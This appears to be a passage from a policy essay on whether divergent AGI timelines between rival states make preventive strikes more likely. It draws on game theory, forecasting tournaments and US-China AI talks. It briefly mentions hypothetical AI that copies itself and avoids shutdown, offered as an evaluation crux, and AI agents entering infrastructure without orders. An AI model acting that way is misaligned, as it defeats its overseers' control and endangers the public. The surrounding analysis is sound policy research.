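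The result depends on both governments believing that sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose two states are level in the race and each can delay the other by six months, but doing so carries a penalty equivalent to a 10-point drop in its own chance of arriving first. If both expect AGI in two years, sabotage raises a state's chance of arriving first by 34 points whether or not its rival does the same. Both therefore do it, the delays cancel, and each bears the penalty for no gain. If both expect AGI in twenty years, sabotage adds only 4 points, so neither does it. If their timelines differ, only the state with the short one attacks.

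This can happen even if neither state knows the other's forecast, because each only has to value delay enough to choose sabotage whatever the other does. If sabotage lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 instead of 10, even two governments with twenty-year timelines will sabotage each other, and each will end up 2 worse off. A Prisoner's Dilemma fixes both players' payoffs in advance, so it can explain why two alarmed governments would waste resources on sabotage, but it is little help in explaining the case of A and B, whose disagreement determines which of them attacks.

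Root's last version adds accumulating risks to both countries, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, and Root finds that these could make cooperation possible. According to RAND, cooperation in the earlier game by Abraham and colleagues similarly depends on whether Washington and Beijing judge that the risks of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* examines how large the risk would have to be. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, a mutual pause is the sole equilibrium only when catastrophe is certain. If the loser's AI can cause one too, a mutual pause can be the sole equilibrium over a range of high probabilities of catastrophe.

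These results also depend on both governments taking the danger seriously at the same time. A discounts a catastrophe that it expects in twenty years, so it may accept everything B says about the risk and still see no reason to give anything up for a pause this year.

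## Whether sharing evidence brings forecasts together

A and B would have less to bargain over if they agreed on a timeline. Each has evidence that the other lacks, such as results from its own laboratories, and sharing it might bring their forecasts closer. But forecasters who spent months exchanging evidence about AI barely changed one another's minds, even though Aumann's agreement theorem seems to imply that sharing evidence would bring forecasts together.

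### Why rational people should agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their estimates are *common knowledge*, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

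Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people think every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one gets heads and the other gets tails, the first now thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3, and the second thinks it is 1/3. Once they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw. They have one head and one tail between them, so both change their estimate to 1/2.

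This is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Three heads and a tail also give an estimate of 2/3, so the figure alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one person says 2/3 after a single toss and the other says 1/3 after four. Together they have seen two heads in five tosses, and the correct estimate is 3/7, or 43%. If the first person had made the four tosses and the second only one, the correct estimate would be 57%. In the same way, a government that announced a two-year timeline would not reveal whether it was relying on one memo or a hundred experiments.

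*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies how people reach agreement by telling each other their estimates and revising them in turn. In an example adapted from Aumann, AI research is equally likely to be in any of four situations, and AGI will arrive within two years in situations 1 and 4 but not in 2 or 3. A's scientists can tell whether the true situation is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). B's scientists can tell only whether it is 4.

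The truth is 1. A has narrowed it down to 1 or 2, so it sees a 50% chance of AGI within two years. B has ruled out only 4, so it sees a 33% chance. B announces its figure, which shows that the truth isn't 4. A then repeats its estimate of 50%. If the truth were 3, A would now know that AGI wasn't close and would have said 0%. B can therefore rule out 3 as well, and it raises its estimate to 50% even though A's figure never changed.

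Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that this exchange of estimates always ends in agreement if the two sides have common priors and a finite number of possible observations. Agreement usually comes quickly, but they construct cases in which both sides repeat the same conflicting estimates for many rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) adds that an outsider who reads a finite record of such an exchange can't rule out that both sides were reasoning correctly. A diplomat who saw two governments repeat their forecasts all week couldn't be sure that the talks had failed.

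People can also agree on a worse estimate than their evidence allows. Suppose two people look at different hidden coins, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Each says 50% whichever side is showing, so they agree but learn nothing from each other's estimates. If they had described what they saw, they would have known the answer. Cases like this are rare, according to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, but they are a reason for governments to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

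### What rival governments lack

Aumann's argument requires the two people to trust what they tell each other. Rival governments have good reasons to misstate their timelines, so this condition fails. They would also struggle to establish common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard to establish what everyone honestly believes. Even if A's president accepted B's forecast as sincere, B would have to know that, and A would have to know that B knew.

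Inspections and leaks could make both problems less severe, but they wouldn't help if the two governments had different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that his theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. They may also suspect each other of bias, including a habit of ignoring unpleasant information.

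Shared evidence can push forecasts apart when forecasters have different priors. Suppose A puts the chance that AGI is two years away at 2% and B puts it at 80%. They share a laboratory result and agree that it is five times as likely if AGI is two years away as if it is more distant. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate rises to 9% and B's to 95%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 78 to 86 percentage points.

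If the result had been five times as likely with AGI *distant*, A's estimate would have fallen to 0.4% and B's to 44%, narrowing the gap to 44 points. In this example, disappointing results bring the governments' estimates together much faster than impressive ones. An impressive result would have to be about 500 times as likely with AGI near to lift both estimates above 90%.

### The persuasion tournament

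The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether months of discussion bring people's views of AI together, although it asked mainly about AI's dangers rather than timelines. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation designed to reward accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other people's predictions.

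In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the tournament's most puzzling scientific result, because the participants had exchanged millions of words and had an incentive to persuade one another.

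The participants had no military secrets to protect and no reason to bluff, so different priors or doubts about each other's judgment explain their continued disagreement better than secrecy does. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their predictions on 38 questions with the outcomes known by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, so their record doesn't yet show which group deserved more trust.

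### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Some readers suspected that the tournament's participants hadn't engaged enough with the other side's arguments. The Institute therefore organized an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked on it in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

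Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

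The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4's release. The Institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the study may overstate how stubborn experts are in general.

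Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the skeptics and the concerned group still disagreed about the danger of AI. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair of participants whose estimates of the risk were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic only slightly more. If they didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each outcome was, the gap would shrink by only about 5% on average. As with A and B's laboratory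 results, most of the expected agreement comes from the alarming event not happening.

Ordinary milestones did no better at bringing the forecasts together. The two groups gave similar chances, 65% and 70%, that AI would reach the study's coding milestone by 2030. If it did, the median concerned participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the median skeptic would put it at 0.12%. Learning whether AI had reached this milestone, or another in mathematics, would slightly widen the typical disagreement.

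The groups also trusted different people. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group's was whether well-known AI safety researchers would become less worried. If those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, but most skeptics wouldn't change theirs. Two governments that set up a joint panel of experts would probably have the same problem unless each already trusted some of the members.

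Researchers in other fields report more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But forecasters who disagree about the year 2100 can't run an experiment to settle their dispute, as scientists often can.

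### From risk to timelines

These results don't apply directly to timelines, because when people expect AGI doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Someone can expect it in two years and still think it will be safe. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by then.

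Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected AI to still struggle with physical work and some important mental tasks, and they thought people might choose not to deploy it widely. Two governments could disagree in the same way about when AI will reach a threshold that depends on military power as well as on what AI can do in a laboratory.

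Timelines should be easier to correct than estimates of extinction risk, because short timelines soon prove right or wrong. If B expects AGI within two years and it hasn't arrived after five, B will have to change its mind. But B may have to decide next month how to respond to a strike, before its forecast can be tested.

The participants also had mostly the same public evidence, whereas governments have secret evidence too. A could learn things from a demonstration of an unreleased system that it would not learn from debate. The studies therefore give strong reason to doubt that talks about public evidence will produce a shared timeline, but much weaker reason to doubt that a government could change a rival's mind by showing it something new.

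### Have new results narrowed the spread?

AI progress since 2022 is a natural test of whether new evidence brings forecasts together. In the tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

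The superforecasters may have learned more from such surprises. In the Institute's spring 2026 survey, they expected AGI two or three years earlier than the experts did, with a similar gap for AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks. The two projects asked different people about different milestones, so this is only weak evidence that the groups' forecasts have moved closer together.

Other gaps between forecasts remain. Many kinds of forecaster have shortened their timelines in recent years, but so have people such as Hassabis and Kokotajlo, whose timelines were already short. So far, the clearest pattern is that forecasters have moved in the same direction, and it is much less clear that they are converging.

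Forecasts can also get closer in years while valuations of a strike move further apart. Suppose new results persuade both governments to cut their timelines by a quarter, A's from twenty years to fifteen and B's from two years to eighteen months. The gap between their timelines falls from 18 years to 13.5. But the loss from the usual strike, a six-month delay to a target with a six-month lead, rises from 4 points to 5 on A's timeline and from 34 to 41 on B's, so the gap between their valuations grows from 30 points to 36.

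### What the governments could agree on

Besides a date, A and B could try to agree on *observable indicators*, such as how to measure the software tasks that AI can complete, without agreeing on what the results mean. They could also make *conditional forecasts* of what each result would imply about the threshold, or agree on how many months of delay a given strike would cause.

The table shows how each agreement would change the estimated harm to B in the earlier case where A and B disagreed about both the timeline and the delay. A thought its strike had delayed B by three months and expected the threshold in twenty years. B thought it had lost a year and expected the threshold in two. The figures are the percentage points by which the strike lowers B's chance of arriving first, calculated with the race-position formula.

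| What they agree on | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 68 | 66 |
| Indicators only | 2 | 68 | 66 |
| A delay of 3 months | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| A delay of 12 months | 8 | 68 | 60 |
| A date 20 years away | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| A date 2 years away | 15 | 68 | 53 |

Agreeing on the date narrows the gap between the two governments slightly more than agreeing on the delay does. If both adopt A's figure, agreeing on the date leaves a gap of 6 points and agreeing on the delay leaves 13. If A instead adopts B's figure, the gaps are 53 and 60, so either agreement can still leave a large dispute.

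Judging by how little the forecasters changed their estimates, a date is also the hardest of these to agree on. Agreeing on how far a strike had set B back could be difficult too. Engineers can count damaged chips, but they would still have to convert that count into months of delay, and B would want to hide what had survived.

Indicators are the easiest to agree on. People whose estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 200 gave almost the same forecast for AI coding. Rival governments could run the same tests on publicly available models, though they would have more trouble testing unreleased ones. Agreeing on indicators alone would leave the gap in the table at 66 points.

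Conditional forecasts could make them useful. Suppose the governments agree on a sign, such as AI completing a year-long research project without human help by the end of next year. If the sign appears, both will put the chance of a two-year threshold at 90%, and if it doesn't, at 5%. They needn't agree on whether it will appear. If A thinks there is a 5% chance of that and B thinks there is a 95% chance, A's overall estimate of an early threshold is 9% and B's is 86%:

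A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 9%

B: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 86%

Suppose they also agree that the usual strike imposes a six-month delay. The strike would be worth 34 points with an early threshold and 4 with a late one, so A now values it at about 7 points and B at about 30. After the deadline, both would value it at 31 points if the sign had appeared and at 5.5 if it hadn't. Their agreement doesn't reduce the dispute over a strike before the deadline, but it could eliminate the dispute over a later one.

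Real governments would find it harder to agree on what the sign meant. In their conditional forecasts, participants in the adversarial collaboration often disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Ten thought that world economic growth above 15% in a single year would raise the risk from AI, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Questions about timelines may be easier to agree on, because an AI that can do more research is at least some evidence that AGI is closer. But someone who expects a twenty-year wait between automated coding and AGI would reject a rule that moved the threshold to two years as soon as AI could code. The sign would have to come late enough to convince A, and B might think that was too late to be useful.

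A conditional forecast with a clear deadline is still the best of these options, because it uses the measurements that governments can most easily share and lets both governments keep their timelines for now. A could break the agreement by dismissing the sign when it appeared, but it would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

Even if A and B agree on none of this, each could still learn what the other believes. The people in the adversarial collaboration learned this about each other in eight weeks, although they had no reason to deceive one another. In the earlier Bayesian example, B became much less sure that A wanted dominance when it realized that A had a long timeline. B only had to believe that A was sincere about its timeline, even if B thought A was wrong about AGI.

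## Whether shared forecasts would make strikes less likely

If State A and State B agreed on one timeline, which the forecasters in those studies could not do, they would stop misreading each other's reactions to a six-month delay. But agreement would also change how much an attacker expects to gain, so whether a strike becomes more or less likely depends largely on the date they agree on.

### Which date they agree on

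If B accepts A's twenty-year timeline, delaying a leader with a six-month lead by six months gains the follower only 4 points, so B loses most of its reason to attack. If A instead adopts B's two-year timeline, the same delay gains the follower 34 points, whichever state is behind. Both governments then have a strong motive to strike, whereas before only B did.

The table shows the race-position formula's results for the same strike under a range of shared timelines. The assumed downside of attacking for the follower, in weapons, diplomatic trouble and risk, is equivalent to 10 points.

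| Shared timeline | Gain from the delay | Net result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34 | +24 |
| 6 years | 13 | +3 |
| 8 years | 10 | 0 |
| 11 years | 7 | −3 |
| 20 years | 4 | −6 |

On these numbers, a strike is worthwhile if the shared timeline is shorter than about eight years, and a compromise between A and B could be longer or shorter than that. If each moves by nine years, they meet at eleven years, and a strike isn't worthwhile. If A divides its timeline by about three and B multiplies its own by about three, they meet at about six years, and a strike is worthwhile.

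On the two-year timeline, even the leader has something to gain from striking. Delaying a rival that is already six months behind would raise the leader's chance of reaching AGI first from 84% to 98%.

Agreement on a short timeline makes threats easier to believe. In the earlier case where B attacks A, A could threaten to retaliate by setting B's program back six months and doing 10 points of other harm. B should hold off if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 77%. While A thinks a six-month delay is minor, B might put that chance at 50% and attack. Once A also thinks it would lose 34 points from such a delay, B might put the chance at 90% and hold off.

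This works only if A can tell who attacked. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a large bombing raid would be obvious, but the culprit in a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A never identifies it as the attacker, the 90% falls to about 68%, and the attack is worth the risk again.

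A shared short timeline can also make each side afraid of being hit first. Suppose A and B are level, both expect the threshold in two years, and a successful first strike would prevent the victim from striking back. Attacking loses a state 50 points, so neither would attack only to gain 34. But a state that waits may lose 34 points if its rival strikes, so it does better to strike first if it thinks there is more than a 47% chance that its rival is about to. With a shared twenty-year timeline, a strike would gain the attacker or lose the victim only 4 points, so a state would do better to wait even if it were certain that its rival was about to attack.

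Two alarmed governments would also have more reason to negotiate, but the promises they exchanged would be worth little after the threshold, which would be only two years away.

Games offer a little evidence that shared expectations don't prevent attacks. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments, such as China and the United States, and as other key players in the AI race. Everyone assumes that radically transformative AI can arrive. Governments that think they are falling behind still sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying it, and the designers say this concern has grown over time. Attacks in a game kill no one, so players may be more willing to order them than real ministers would be.

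### Leaders who expect rapid change

The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by RAND. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect international politics. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting, apply them to AGI, and use three scenarios to consider how the temptation could lead to war.

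In their working paper, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is a political judgment without a percentage, so it is hard to compare with Delaney's estimate of a 42% chance that China both fears disempowerment and inflicts a six-month delay. The two judgments may conflict less than they seem to, because sabotage or a cyberattack could cause such a delay without starting a war.

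The finding about monopolies is surprising given the race-position formula alone, because the formula gives a six-month delay more value to the follower than to the leader. But a state that already has AGI may have better weapons and so expect to lose less in a war. It also needs a forecast less, because it knows that AGI is possible and has seen what it can do. If its rival is six months behind, a six-month delay doubles the length of its monopoly.

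The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, widens the subject from preventive war to all preventive military action. It finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to have rapid and transformative effects. So if both governments came to share that expectation, the danger would increase even though they no longer misunderstood each other.

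In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, asks whether it is better to inform policymakers fully about how powerful AI could change the world, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive (Clark, 2025). He thinks this research gives some reason to doubt the answer most people would immediately give, that keeping leaders in the dark is crazy.

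The case for silence is still weak. Governments have intelligence services and read the newspapers, so silence can't keep the idea from them for long. A government that ignored AGI for years and then became convinced during a crisis would have had no time to protect its data centers or work out what its rival wanted. In the earlier example, A set its deterrent too low because it didn't know how much B valued delay.

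Burdette and Demelash worry about leaders who believe both that AGI will arrive soon and that it will bring great power. The United States and China may disagree about the second belief. In a report, the American bank JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most advanced AI will give its owner an unassailable strategic advantage, and China as betting on adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems. This is the bank's interpretation of how each country behaves, and the governments' own views may be less clear-cut. But if it is roughly right, Washington and Beijing could agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still disagree about the value of a six-month delay.

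Changing beliefs about the winner's power can therefore reduce the value of a strike as much as changing beliefs about dates. Lowering the winner's advantage, *W*, from 1 to 0.3 on a two-year timeline has about the same effect as moving the shared timeline from two years to eight. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American national security circles wrongly picture a sprint to AGI that somebody will win in the next few years, and that a better picture is a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. A government that believed this would see less point in delaying its rival by six months, however soon it expected AGI.

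### Whether ambiguity is the greater danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps is much more hopeful about shared expectations. In her chapter of the collection, she argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are deeply uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions. States can manage some of this risk but may still miscalculate. A faster and more open race could therefore make the world more stable, because rivals would form consistent expectations and understand the risks in the same way. She also describes AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could help governments predict better and so have fewer misunderstandings.

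Miles Brundage argues the reverse in the next chapter. He thinks speed makes the race dangerous, because companies and countries that fear losing cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. The collection's editors say that choosing between the two positions will probably depend on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes openness less likely.

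Kreps is persuasive about misreading, since clear evidence about the date of AGI would remove most of the difference between A's and B's valuations of delay. But her remedy would speed up the race, which would bring the threshold nearer and make each month of delay more valuable to a follower that could close the gap. AGI might also help with prediction, but only after the period in which a state would strike to prevent it.

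Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a RAND paper, makes this point in general terms. Uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

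Which effect is stronger depends on how large the drawbacks of a strike are. The government in the earlier example saw a 20% chance of a two-year threshold and otherwise expected to wait twenty years, so it valued the usual strike at about 10 points on average. If the drawbacks amount to 8 points, it attacks while unsure, and learning the true date would have an 80% chance of stopping it. If they amount to 15 points, it does not attack while unsure, but learning the date would have a 20% chance of giving it a reason to.

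Between nuclear powers, the case where war would be very damaging seems more realistic. If Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, that is probably because most leaders would think it too damaging to risk for an uncertain gain. Clarity would then remove a reason to hold back more often than a reason to attack. This applies only to the decision to attack, but after a strike, clarity would still help the target understand it, which is closer to Kreps's concern about miscalculation.

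### Knowing a forecast without sharing it

If A knows that B expects the threshold in two years, A can use that to predict B's reaction even if A thinks the forecast is wrong.

Suppose A wants to attack B's data center for a reason unrelated to AGI, such as disabling military servers, and values that result at 10 points. B is six months ahead, and the attack would delay it by six months. B will retaliate with as much harm as it thinks it has suffered.

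| Beliefs | A's gain | Reprisal A expects | Actual reprisal | Does A strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A expects 20 years, B expects 2, and A assumes that B agrees with it | 14 | 4 | 34 | Yes, and regrets it |
| A expects 20 years, B expects 2, and A knows this | 14 | 34 | 34 | No |
| Both expect 20 years and know it | 14 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Both expect 2 years and know it | 44 | 34 | 34 | Yes |

A holds back only when it knows that the two governments disagree. When they share a timeline, a proportionate reprisal cancels the months A has gained but leaves it with the 10 points it originally wanted, so A strikes. The resulting exchange does little damage if the shared timeline is long, but it is more than eight times as severe if the timeline is short, even though each government knew what the other would do.

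Learning a rival's timeline can also make an attack more attractive. In the opposite case, A leads, and B would gain 34 points by attacking but lose 2. If B assumes that A shares its short timeline, it expects to lose another 34 points to a reprisal, for a net loss of 2. If B then learns that A considers a six-month delay minor, it may expect to lose only 4 points to a reprisal, for a net gain of 28. Even if B expects to lose another 20 points because A is angry about the dead and afraid of looking weak, it still expects a net gain of 8.

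So B has a good reason to let A know its timeline, because this protects B. A has a reason to keep its own relaxed timeline quiet, or at least to say clearly that it would punish an attack for other reasons. If both governments just published their forecasts, it would help B and might endanger A.

### Agreement about the dangers of racing

In the prisoner's dilemma model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries already agree about AGI's benefits and risks. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to managing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI. The other still benefits by adopting the technology later, but less than the first mover does.

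Even if the countries agree on all this, they may still race. Abraham and colleagues find that both are likely to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster. If the risks seem larger than the benefit, they may accelerate anyway, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why both outcomes are possible. Being first is worth 40 points more than being second. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If the winner built its AGI at the faster pace, both countries suffer the same expected harm.

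If that harm is below 15 points, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the harm is above 60, neither has any reason to accelerate. Between 15 and 60, they have a coordination problem, in which each does better by matching the other's choice.

In that middle range, each country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a harm of 20 points, a country should go slowly only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With a harm of 30, a one-third chance is enough. Each government therefore has to recognize the danger and be confident that its rival does too. Abraham and colleagues say that the incentives will favor acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

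The date of AGI hardly affects which kind of game the two countries face. If both discount the future at the same rate, moving the threshold from two years away to twenty shrinks the present value of the prize and the harm in the same proportion. A short timeline could raise the expected harm by leaving less time for safety work, which would push the countries towards the coordination problem. But for governments that want to stop racing, a shared estimate of the danger would be more useful than a shared estimate of the date. Judging by the adversarial collaboration, it may also be harder to reach.

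### The channels that exist

Three bodies could in principle give rival governments a common view of AI, but none currently produces a shared forecast for that purpose.

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews published research on what AI can do and what risks it poses. The United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025 to do similar work every year. Both can describe the range of expert opinion, and a government can accept their summaries without admitting anything about its own programs. Neither has access to unreleased models unless the owners grant it, so both may be late to cover the developments that would most change a forecast.

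The source of a shared estimate will also affect who accepts it. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to a foreign ministry statement reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Officials in Beijing might therefore accept a UN estimate more easily than one from an American laboratory.

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. Their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026). In September the two teams discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set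 up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

The two sides later set the next round for November 27, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on November 24, still described the meeting as set for that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

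Trump and Xi had already talked about AI in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into a specific definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times reported that Xi's public comments were about guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control.

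None of this amounts to a shared threshold, and timelines aren't on the planned agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, keeping people in command, and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the two sides to define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and to set rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't comply.

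Those definitions could give A and B an observable indicator that both could accept without agreeing on a date. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen summit, the public statements still didn't explain what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

An incident channel could still prevent a government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure without orders. It isn't clear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. A warning would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, since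 a real attacker would rarely give up surprise. An explanation after the damage would be much easier to fake.

Talks of this kind may also be easiest when a strike is least likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the same newspaper that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks, and that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Washington came to believe that China was about to overtake it, that freedom might disappear when the two governments most needed to talk. Competition continued around the time of the summit, with the United States tightening its rules on remote access to advanced chips on November 16.

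Domestic politics could interrupt the talks as well. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised. In the week of the summit, Trump suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. He could have said this if he expected AGI in twenty years, because the sale would be harmless, or in two, because the race would be over by then. Beijing therefore couldn't learn much about his timeline from the offer.

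### What a government could safely disclose

A shared forecast needs evidence, and much of the best evidence about AI progress is hidden inside laboratories. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Unlike nuclear technology, which needs observable equipment and has a narrow range of uses, AI has civilian and military forms that are closely integrated and often work in the same way. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

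A government could release some things at much less risk than others.

| Disclosure | What the rival learns | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for released models | How far public AI has progressed | Almost nothing |
| A rough capability band for the best unreleased model | How close the program may be to the threshold | A reason to strike soon |
| The share of AI research done without people | Whether an intelligence recursion has begun | Commercial methods, if the details are included |
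| A warning about a runaway AI agent | That the damage was an accident | Weak security |
| Locations and spare capacity of data centers | How quickly the program could recover | A list of targets |

The safest disclosures tend to be the least informative. Public panels can handle test results for released models. These results would help keep the two governments' views of current AI roughly the same, but they wouldn't reveal a sudden advance inside a company.

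A government could disclose more by announcing a capability band, without revealing how its model works. For example, it could announce that its best system can complete research tasks that take a person between a week and a month. But if this corrected a rival's AGI forecast from twenty years away to two, the leader would have given the rival a reason to attack. It would be safer to protect the program before disclosing the band.

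Disclosing recovery capacity raises a similar problem. An attacker might not bother to strike if it knew its target could rebuild in six weeks, but it would want proof, and it could use that proof to identify more sites to attack. The target could instead demonstrate recovery by shutting down one site and moving the work elsewhere, without revealing where all its spare machines are.

### Measures that need no agreed date

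Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups, which need different amounts of information about the rival's forecast. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities, and this works whatever the attacker expects. If it threatens retaliation instead, it needs to know roughly how much the attacker values delay. Rewards such as openness or shared technology depend on both sides' valuations, because they have to be worth more to the attacker than the strike and still be acceptable to the target.

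Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy tries to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, and doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down.

In the race-position formula, resilience shortens the delay and countermeasures lower *W*, the winner's advantage. If resilience halves the usual delay to three months, the attacker's gain on the two-year timeline falls from 34 points to 15. If countermeasures also halve *W*, the gain falls to about 7.5, too little to justify a strike that loses the attacker 10 points. On the twenty-year timeline, the two changes together reduce the gain from 4 points to 1. These measures reduce the attacker's gain under either forecast and don't require agreement about AGI.

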